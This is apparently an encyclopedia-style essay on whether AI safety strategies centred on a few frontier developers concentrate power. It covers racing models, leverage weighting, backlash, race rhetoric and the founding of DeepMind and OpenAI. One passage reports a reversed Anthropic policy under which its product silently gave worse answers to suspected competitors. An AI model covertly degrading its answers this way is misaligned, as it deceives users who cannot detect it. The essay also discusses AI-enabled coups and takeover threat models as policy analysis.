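# AI safety strategies that rely on a few developers, and whether they concentrate power

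## Safety strategies that assume a few AI developers

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals its developers never intended. Much of this work focuses on a few frontier developers, which are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Much of the work consists of advising these companies, writing rules for them, or helping the more careful ones keep up with the rest. Critics object that this gives the companies power they should not have. Whether they are right is partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ by strategy.

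A funder with a fixed budget might have to choose between two proposals. One would pay for staff to advise three leading AI developers on testing their models and protecting them from theft. The other would pay for defences that help no matter who builds a dangerous system. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI at Princeton, describe several such defences in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026): bounties for people who report software flaws, screening of orders for synthetic biological material, and mock attacks that expose weak points in hospitals and power grids.

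Funding the advisers could easily be a better use of money than funding the defences. If those three labs build the systems that matter, a few dozen people in the right meetings can change how the systems work before any hospital has to defend itself against them. But if a fourth company overtakes the three, or somebody publishes a comparable model a few months later, much of the advice will have gone to the wrong people. The defences would still work then, but they are slow and need many agencies to cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US federal government does badly.

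Countries face the same choice. According to the think-tank commentary *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026), Washington and industry leaders devote substantial resources to restricting access to strong models but underfund measures that would help societies withstand cyberattacks.

The advisers are an example of a few-actor bet, a strategy that helps mainly if a small number of developers or states control the most capable AI. The term implies nothing about motive. Strategies depend on having few actors to different degrees, as Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) shows. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, recommends research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. A method cheap enough for any lab to adopt would help whether there were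 three developers or thirty. He also recommends backing a "successful, careful AI lab", which would help most if that lab got several months ahead of everyone else and spent the lead on safety research. His proposal for voluntary standards starts with a few actors and spreads to many. Several top labs sign up, holdouts find it harder to attract talent and customers, and governments later copy the standards into law. Karnofsky calls helping labs the "trickiest and highest-downside intervention" on his list, and discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

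Few-actor bets take six main forms:

- Donors and researchers put money and people into labs they consider careful, so that a careful lab is among the leaders.
- Governments require licences, forbidding companies to train or release certain models without prior permission.
- Legislatures place duties only on developers above a certain revenue or above a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training.
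- Developers or governments restrict the release of the strongest models to chosen users.
- A state merges the leading efforts into a single project, or backs a few national champions with money, contracts or protection so that they lead on its behalf.
- Leading labs agree to pacing, or a rule imposes it: they deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities improve.

Critics have accused all six strategies of concentrating power. Critics of pacing, for example, say that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate the leaders' power just as many others are trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

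### Capability, market share and political power

Concentration means that few actors hold something, and people who argue about it in AI often fail to say what.

The power being concentrated may be capability, meaning the ability to train and run the strongest models. In June 2026, Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another, so a few companies shared the frontier. The power may instead be market share, measured in customers and revenue. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), worry that a few companies would become single points of failure for everything that others build on their models. Or it may be political power, the ability to shape what governments do and, at the extreme, to replace them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), describe that extreme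 as power held by so few people that most others lose theirs.

Some influence doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Myers West observes in *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* that the firms with the data and computing infrastructure have also steered AI research for over a decade, by shaping which work advances researchers' careers and which is considered cutting-edge.

The three kinds can change independently. Suppose a legislature orders every large developer to write a safety plan, and sets up a committee to advise the regulator on what a good plan contains. After the law passes, there are still five labs with the same customers. But hardly anyone outside the labs understands the strongest models, so lab employees fill the committee, and officials who used to hear from them twice a year now hear from them every week. Political power has shifted towards the labs while capability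 and market share have stayed the same, so counting labs would not reveal the change.

At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that President Trump also signed. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the document recommends internal controls and puts each company's board in charge of its audits, but gives no government body the right to see the findings or punish a breach. Görgen, a critic, concludes that self-regulation had become state policy. An unenforceable promise may be worth little, and this one did not change the number of labs, but it gave the companies official standing.

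AI capability can also become concentrated without political power following. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. Having the best model would not give the company an army. These figures are gut estimates fed through a simple model, so the reasoning behind the gap is more useful than the exact numbers.

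Over longer periods, each kind of power helps build the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that gain economically by replacing people with AI, then spend the gains on shaping policy and public opinion, which brings them further gains. The main fear it describes is that humanity as a whole will lose influence, whoever owns the AI, but the same cycle would be just as effective at increasing the power of a few owners.

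When such a loop has run for long enough, concentration becomes entrenched, meaning it is hard to reverse because rules, costs or alliances protect those who hold the power. A lead of a few months over rivals is not entrenchment. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, argues that AI-enabled concentration would probably entrench itself, since those in power could use their AI advantage to secure their position.

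### Predicting, preferring and causing

In disputes about safety strategies that rely on a few AI developers, people conflate three claims: that only a few developers will lead, that it is better if only a few lead, and that someone's actions keep the number small.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that AI tends by its structure to concentrate power. He attributed this to scaling laws rather than regulation. Scaling laws describe how models regularly improve as developers spend more resources on them. He argued that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports these claims, along with his statement that Anthropic has favoured policies that slow the frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. According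 to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei also called his view very different from saying that only one or a few companies would exist.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes the same prediction but opposes the outcome. He also sees frontier AI development concentrating in a few closed labs because of cost, which he puts at billions of dollars for a new frontier model. He wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons to counter this concentration.

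It is harder to tell whether safety thinkers prefer to have few developers, because many descriptions of their views come from opponents. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, says that many safety thinkers would prefer a smaller set of models under tight control, a view he rejects. Some no doubt would. But Karnofsky says he hopes safe actors will team up until they outnumber the unsafe ones and can slow or stop them. That preference is about who leads, and two careful labs or twenty might satisfy it, though a plan that relies on one careful lab's lead tends to favor fewer labs.

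A safety strategy can limit the number of developers even if it neither assumes nor favors having only a few. A licensing rule that only rich companies can afford to satisfy keeps out entrants even if its drafters expected dozens of developers and wished for more. Companies can also hinder competitors through their terms of use. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic drew criticism in 2026 for a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic then reversed the policy.

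People often confuse claims about motives with claims about effects, and so answer an objection that nobody made. A critic shows that a policy would shrink the field and concludes that its backers wanted that, or a backer shows that the motive was honest and concludes that the field is safe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good reply to the accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't address worries about effects. Similarly, the July 2026 statement in which Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models settles what the company asked for, but not whether the measures it did ask for make life harder for open-weight developers. One can investigate those effects without knowing anyone's motives.

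### Leverage weighting

A planner need not think a future likely in order to plan for it. Leverage weighting means giving a possible future extra weight in one's plans because one's efforts would matter more there:

planning weight = probability of the future × difference one's effort makes in it

One commenter proposed essentially this in *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a LessWrong discussion about which arrival dates for human-level AI to prepare for. Another compared the idea to voting, since a vote matters most in a close election. A more specific version in the discussion approximates the difference effort makes as *p* − *p*², where *p* is the chance of disaster in the future under consideration. This gives 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.09 at *p* = 0.1 or 0.9. The exact curve is a guess, but its shape makes sense because effort changes little when disaster is either very unlikely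 or almost certain.

The funder may think it less likely than not that today's three leading labs will build the decisive systems and still pay for the advisers, because a modest grant reaches most of the decision-makers in a three-lab future but hardly any among fifty developers. This is reasonable as long as the funder doesn't mistake the weight they give a scenario in planning for its probability. The formula also treats that probability as fixed, which is wrong if the grant itself makes a three-lab future more likely.

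Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to timing. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, by 2035 and by 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of the current front-runners in the United States very likely gets there first, but by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to lead. Investing in today's front-runners is therefore most worthwhile if full automation comes soon, and the same presumably holds for advising them.

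But the note also multiplies by the value of whatever future the effort saves, which it estimates is 30–50% higher for 2035 than for 2027. At 50%, someone who could cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do more good in the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage that, and that funders probably have more leverage in the 2035 case.

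The early futures are less valuable mainly because they carry a greater risk of extreme power concentration. Backing today's leading developers is therefore most likely to succeed in the same futures where power concentration most reduces the value of success. A funder who counts only the reduction in takeover risk will overrate the advisers.

### Who gains, compared with what, and for how long

Describing a strategy as one that "concentrates power" does not identify who gains power or over whom. A licensing regime gives the licensing agency more power over every lab, and gives licensed labs more power over companies that want to enter the market. Whether that is good depends on whom one fears. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes exclusive access to certain AI capabilities as a way a small group could seize a state, and its remedies include empowering multiple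 actors. On that view, a restricted model is more dangerous in the hands of one government office than shared among several bodies that can check one another, even though the number of labs is the same.

A strategy's effect on concentration should be judged against what would have happened without it, not against the day before it began, since the frontier would have changed anyway. If training costs would have left only four labs at the frontier with or without licensing, licensing did not cause that concentration. Konwinski concedes that even a well-resourced commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, so the critics' alternative would also have few leaders, at least by spending. The comparison should also include what the money and political attention could have achieved if used elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access gains a few months at most, and that governments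 that neglect broader defences in the meantime will be forced into harsher measures later.

It also matters whether anyone can undo a rule. Anthropic dropped its policy on competing systems after an outcry. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that US export controls on encryption software took longer to undo, but court rulings and executive action eventually rolled them back. They contrast this with the growth of federal surveillance, which the country accepted after the terrorist attacks that followed the invention of dynamite. For an AI rule, the relevant questions are who could repeal it and whether the companies it favours would by then have the money and standing to stop them.

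## The case for few developers, and how acting on it changes the odds

The safety argument for having few AI developers has three premises. First, developers who race one another cut corners on safety, and they cut fewer when there are fewer competitors. Second, when there are only a few developers, each can check whether the others keep their promises. Third, a small group is easier for advisers and regulators to reach. Someone could accept one of these premises and reject the others, but the argument depends mostly on the claim about racing, which researchers have also worked out in the most mathematical detail.

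### A model of racing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

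A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point on rivals who may be several points ahead. If *µ* is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully careful one.

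Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The simplest case is one where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

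*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

with a ceiling of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face 80%.

In this formula, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. With *µ* = 2 and full enmity, five teams face a 60% risk. Cutting the number of teams to two brings the risk to zero, and so does keeping all five and lowering enmity to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, none of which requires fewer developers. They also recommend encouraging teams to merge. Proposals to replace several projects with a single national one share this idea.

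### What teams know about one another

More information makes the race more dangerous than ignorance does. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At full enmity and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
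| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a race between two highly capable teams can be very dangerous if they are evenly matched.

However, adding teams lowers the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. This gives opponents of concentration little support, because extra teams still raise the risk in the dangerous races. At the same enmity, they begin to lower it only around *µ* = 3.8, where it is already down to about 5%.

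Knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if both enmity and *µ* are low. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that public information is safer in more cases when luck affects who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, while in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of two states, a higher score only improves the odds. Public information is then less risky than private information unless a small lead nearly decides the race, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

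All these results concern the probability of disaster. A team that wins without a disaster counts as a success, whatever it does with its AI afterwards. The model can therefore support the claim that fewer racers are safer, but it gives no basis for judging whether that safety is worth the power the winner would hold.

### Fewer labs or a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that labs race harder when there are more of them, but finds a remedy that works much better than removing labs. In the paper's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Spending more improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business. Each lab considers only its own share of that risk.

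In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two labs, this takes about 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four, it takes under 15 months and the risk is 81%. But if a common rule binds all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%, a much larger reduction than removing one lab achieves.

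The levels mean little by themselves, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same as labs enter. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five labs.

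In this model, labs race because they have a chance at a private lead, so many developers without private leads would be safer than three with them. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and only in part, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

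One advantage of having few developers is that restraint spreads more easily among them. When a lab slows down alone, its rivals may slow too or may speed up to take its place. Gan's condition for rivals to slow in response to a small change is that the prize, divided by what each lab keeps if it survives without winning, exceeds *n*(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labs. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four, so the condition is easiest to meet with two.

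*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) goes further in favour of having few developers. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, but raises it when there are many. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A government that followed this advice would be deliberately betting on a few developers.

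### Promises and access

If every developer inspects every other, three developers form three pairs and ten form 45. A shared inspector removes most of the difference because it visits each developer only once. Inspection is necessary because, at the pace set by the common rule, each of the labs Gan describes would gain by speeding up again. Any joint slowdown, including the one proposed in 2026, faces this problem.

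Having few parties is not enough to prevent a race. Only six companies signed the White House commitment of September 2026, but it doesn't limit how fast each company moves, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on just two firms, in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on races between states, describes a pact that can be self-enforcing, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

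Verification also lets rivals see each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge usually raises the danger unless an agreement stops the teams from acting on it. A system that reveals everyone's progress but can't restrain anyone could therefore be worse than no system. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust and agreement harder to build.

The premise about access is true, but everyone else can easily reach the same small group too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how a few people who had overlapped at a Washington think tank and a White House office did the key work on the Biden administration's 2022 controls on chip exports to China. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded that think tank and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. It is also Transformer's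 main funder, as the outlet discloses. When the administration changed, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and officials with ties to a different circle of investors took over AI policy. Access to a few decision-makers can bring quick results, but it can disappear as soon as those people leave.

### A bet that changes its own odds

Leverage weighting misleads when the effort itself changes how likely a future is. A simple example shows by how much.

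Suppose AI ends up either concentrated or dispersed, with equal probability, and that the concentrated future is worse by 20 units of value. A few-actor strategy adds 10 units if the future is concentrated and 1 if it is dispersed. A broad strategy, such as better defences against cyberattacks, adds 4 in either. Setting the dispersed future without any strategy at 0 gives:

| | Concentrated | Dispersed | Average at even odds |
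|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Few-actor strategy | −10 | 1 | −4.5 |
| Broad strategy | −16 | 4 | −6 |

The few-actor strategy leads by 1.5 units. Now let it raise the probability of concentration by *d*. Its expected value becomes:

(0.5 + *d*) × (−10) + (0.5 − *d*) × 1 = −4.5 − 11*d*

This equals the broad strategy's −6 when 11*d* = 1.5, so *d* is about 0.136. The strategy therefore does worse than the broad one if it raises the chance of concentration by more than about 14 percentage points, from 50% to above 64%. The multiplier is 11 rather than 20 because the strategy makes the concentrated future less bad.

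The broad strategy could also change the probability of concentration. Lowering it by 7.5 percentage points would erase the few-actor strategy's 1.5-unit lead, even if that strategy had no side effect.

Much depends on the 20 units. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between great powers to build superintelligence would endanger liberal democracy as well as risk war and loss of control. Readers who fear a single powerful winner may find 20 too low, but someone persuaded by the race models might think the concentrated future *better* by 20. The few-actor strategy is then worth 30 in the concentrated future and 1 in the dispersed one, against 24 and 4 for the broad strategy. Its lead becomes 1.5 + 29*d*, so each percentage point added to the probability of concentration adds 0.29 units. For this reader, the few-actor strategy does worse than the broad one only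 if it makes concentration less likely by more than about 5 percentage points.

Making a concentrated future more likely can count in the few-actor strategy's favor even for people who dislike concentration. If that future would be worse than the dispersed one by less than 9 units without the strategy, the strategy improves it enough to make it better than the dispersed one, so making it more likely helps. Two funders can agree on everything the strategy does and still disagree on whether this side effect counts for or against it.

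A small donor's grant could neither shift the odds by 14 points nor deliver 10 units of benefit. Suppose the donor pays for a thousandth of either strategy. The few-actor option then leads by 0.0015 units. So small a grant barely improves the concentrated future, which remains almost 20 units worse than the dispersed one. The lead vanishes if the grant raises the chance of concentration by 0.0015/20, or 0.0075 percentage points.

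Nobody could detect a change that small. What a small actor can compare is the ratio between the two effects. The few-actor option is better only if

lead over the broad strategy ÷ increase in the probability of concentration > how much worse the concentrated future is

In this example, the donor needs at least 0.2 units of lead for every percentage point of shift. The test is also stricter than the original scaled down by a factor of 1,000, which would allow a shift of 0.014 points (a thousandth of 14), nearly twice the small donor's actual limit.

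### How a bet could move the odds

Money is the most obvious channel. A grant or investment pays for a lab's next model and may convince other investors that the lab is worth backing. Talent is another, since researchers who join the leading labs are no longer available to universities, regulators or smaller rivals. Rules can add costs that only large developers can bear, or keep key inputs from some competitors, as the chip controls on China do. A lab that officials consult and treat as the responsible one gains legitimacy that its competitors lack. Expectations also matter, because investors and governments that think only a few developers can win will back those few.

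Regulation and safety research can also help smaller developers compete. A rule can apply only to the largest developers, and published safety research saves small developers the cost of doing it themselves. A grant to a lab changes very little if it replaces money the lab would have raised elsewhere.

When a strategy relies on a few developers, its effects on legitimacy and expectations are harder to trace than its effects on money and rules, which leave records. It could therefore do the most damage there without its backers noticing.

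### Power-seeking and backlash

Ngo (2024) argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants, and try to keep research and model weights from being released. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, did not call these actions selfish or even mistaken, since nobody achieves much without some power. But he thought that the community's urgency, focus on results and reliance on like-minded elites made it seek power more than most other advocacy groups do.

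Outsiders can't easily tell good motives from bad ones, so they look at who gains power, and they resist. Ngo's examples include criticism of closed models and billionaire philanthropy, and the growth around open-source AI of an "accelerationist" movement, which wants faster technological progress. He also expected the struggle to get harder as more people realise that control over AI is worth having, because those who are best at winning power will join in. He recommended work that informs the public or prevents concentration of power, and giving more weight to decision-makers' competence than to whether they already worry about AI. He also advised people to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome, since that makes them want to control everyone else.

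In the discussions that followed, some readers pointed out that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than the people he was criticising, and stood to gain if they lost influence. Ngo answered that the public already expects companies to seek power. Others doubted the comparison with other movements and asked whether large environmental organisations were any different. Ngo replied that he had said "most" groups, not all. Neither Ngo nor his critics offered measurements.

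A better objection is that asking a government to regulate AI doesn't put the person asking in charge. That is true of an ordinary campaigner, but Ngo responded that most proposals for safety regulation would have safety specialists decide which models are allowed, which increases specialists' power even if the people who proposed it never take the job.

Critics also argued that the backlash would have come anyway, because accelerationists want fast progress and were bound to oppose anyone who wanted to slow it. But Ngo thought opposition to open-source AI had turned a scattered group of anonymous accounts into an organised political force. A reader who later reviewed Ngo's post accepted its facts but thought it had little practical value, because almost any issue that becomes prominent in the United States also becomes polarised. If so, a more modest safety movement would have met much of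 the same hostility. Nobody has found a way to tell how much of the backlash the movement provoked and how much would have happened anyway.

For the funder in the example, backlash matters even if it doesn't change the odds of a concentrated future. If it reduces the few-actor strategy's benefit in that future from 10 units to 7, the strategy's average benefit falls to 4 and it no longer beats the broad strategy. Backlash could also lower or raise the odds. A stronger open-source movement would lower them by spreading capability, while a political revolt against safety rules could raise them by removing duties that had applied only to the largest developers.

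### Talking a race into existence

Expectations can be self-fulfilling. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either the race or the description could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real events, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China's stated aim of leading the world in AI.

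This can happen even when both sides act in good faith. American officials who believe that China is racing will hurry their own developers. Chinese officials will see this and conclude that they should hurry too, which confirms what the Americans believed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same point against a common defence of racing, which treats the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma where each side should race whatever the other does. If racing makes the opponent more likely to race, a country that counts only the benefits of speed will overestimate the value of racing.

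Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025. According to Transformer, he calls the story of a US–Chinese race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could bring about the race it describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a fuller version of the argument, which is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strong form of the story comes almost entirely from the West, and the existing race to human-level AI is mainly among American companies.

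The evidence on China gives this some support. Transformer, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, reports that China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading applications through the economy and never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence. The government had made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a serious state effort would require. However, several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build human-level AI, and the national plan released in March 2026 cautiously promises to explore paths to it. After some nine years, American talk of a race had not become a self-fulfilling prophecy in Beijing, which suggests that its effect there is slower or weaker than critics fear.

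The talk had clearer results in Washington. Transformer describes companies invoking China to oppose a California safety bill and to seek military contracts. OpenAI's submission on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every policy the company wanted, including faster construction of data centres. People worried about AI safety also contributed to the talk. Amodei wrote in 2024 of a coalition of democracies that would advance quickly while denying its rivals advanced chips. This strategy relies on a few states, and rivals who hear it argued for in public learn that a race is on.

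It is hard to test directly whether such beliefs make developers more reckless, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment that comes close, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Volunteers played a game in pairs. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but added to their risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, though the researchers had predicted it would. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead.

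The players could see the true score and every race had two contestants, so the experiment can't show how exaggerated talk affects racers or whether they would behave worse if there were more of them. It does make the worry about rhetoric more plausible. If people take risks because they think they are losing, a government or lab that constantly hears it is about to fall behind may cut corners even when it is well ahead.

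## Funding and staffing safety-minded labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind all had founders or early backers who thought advanced AI could be disastrous. Most of them reasoned that somebody would build it anyway, so careful people should be among the first. Each attempt to put careful people in the lead created another competitor, although critics see the strategy as a way of concentrating power.

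### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and already worried about its dangers. The early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to research on AI risk, and Elon Musk, who said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. Hassabis has suggested that when superintelligence gets close, researchers should perhaps stop improving their systems and study them in minute detail. A lab that did this could be overtaken unless it was well ahead of its competitors.

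Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and promised its founders an ethics board, but never named the members. The sale ended whatever influence the early investors had as shareholders.

Google's ownership worried other people concerned about AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and by OpenAI. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he wrote that the aim was individual empowerment and that a "distributed" future seemed safest. In the same message he suggested that five people, including himself and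 Musk, should decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious.

The founders of OpenAI were also less committed to openness than its name suggests. They wanted to spread the benefits of AI widely, but they expected that a small group might have to keep the science to itself. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to the others that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant that everyone should benefit, and that publishing the science was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. Two months later Greg Brockman, another founder, told a magazine's fact checker that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

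OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff before it opened. On the day OpenAI was announced in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits, and he asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that they had raised every salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people. OpenAI's arrival added another team and some hostility between teams, both of which make disaster more likely in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

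According to OpenAI, its leaders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. The founders then negotiated over a new structure and who would control it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts how Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In another passage, in *OpenAI Email Archives*, they reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that Musk feared Hassabis could create one, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could do the same.

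Musk left the board in 2018 and later sued, arguing that Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit mission. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. The emails are still good evidence of what the founders feared, though people recruiting staff and raising money have reasons to sound high-minded.

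### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years, and Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He planned to visit about once a week and to oversee safety and governance with another board member. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from OpenAI's use of the money.

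Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few companies openly trying to build transformative AI, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit that description best. It hoped that involvement with such a company would make safety research more respectable, create jobs for people who wanted to do it, and give Open Philanthropy some influence if transformative AI seemed near.

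It also used leverage weighting, though not under that name. It reasoned that its work on AI risk would matter much more if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization". The prediction about OpenAI has held up well, since it became one of the three leaders within a decade.

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly. It thought broad distribution might reduce the risks, but that institutions might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. Sutskever's email predates the grant by more than a year, which suggests that the funder did not talk OpenAI out of openness.

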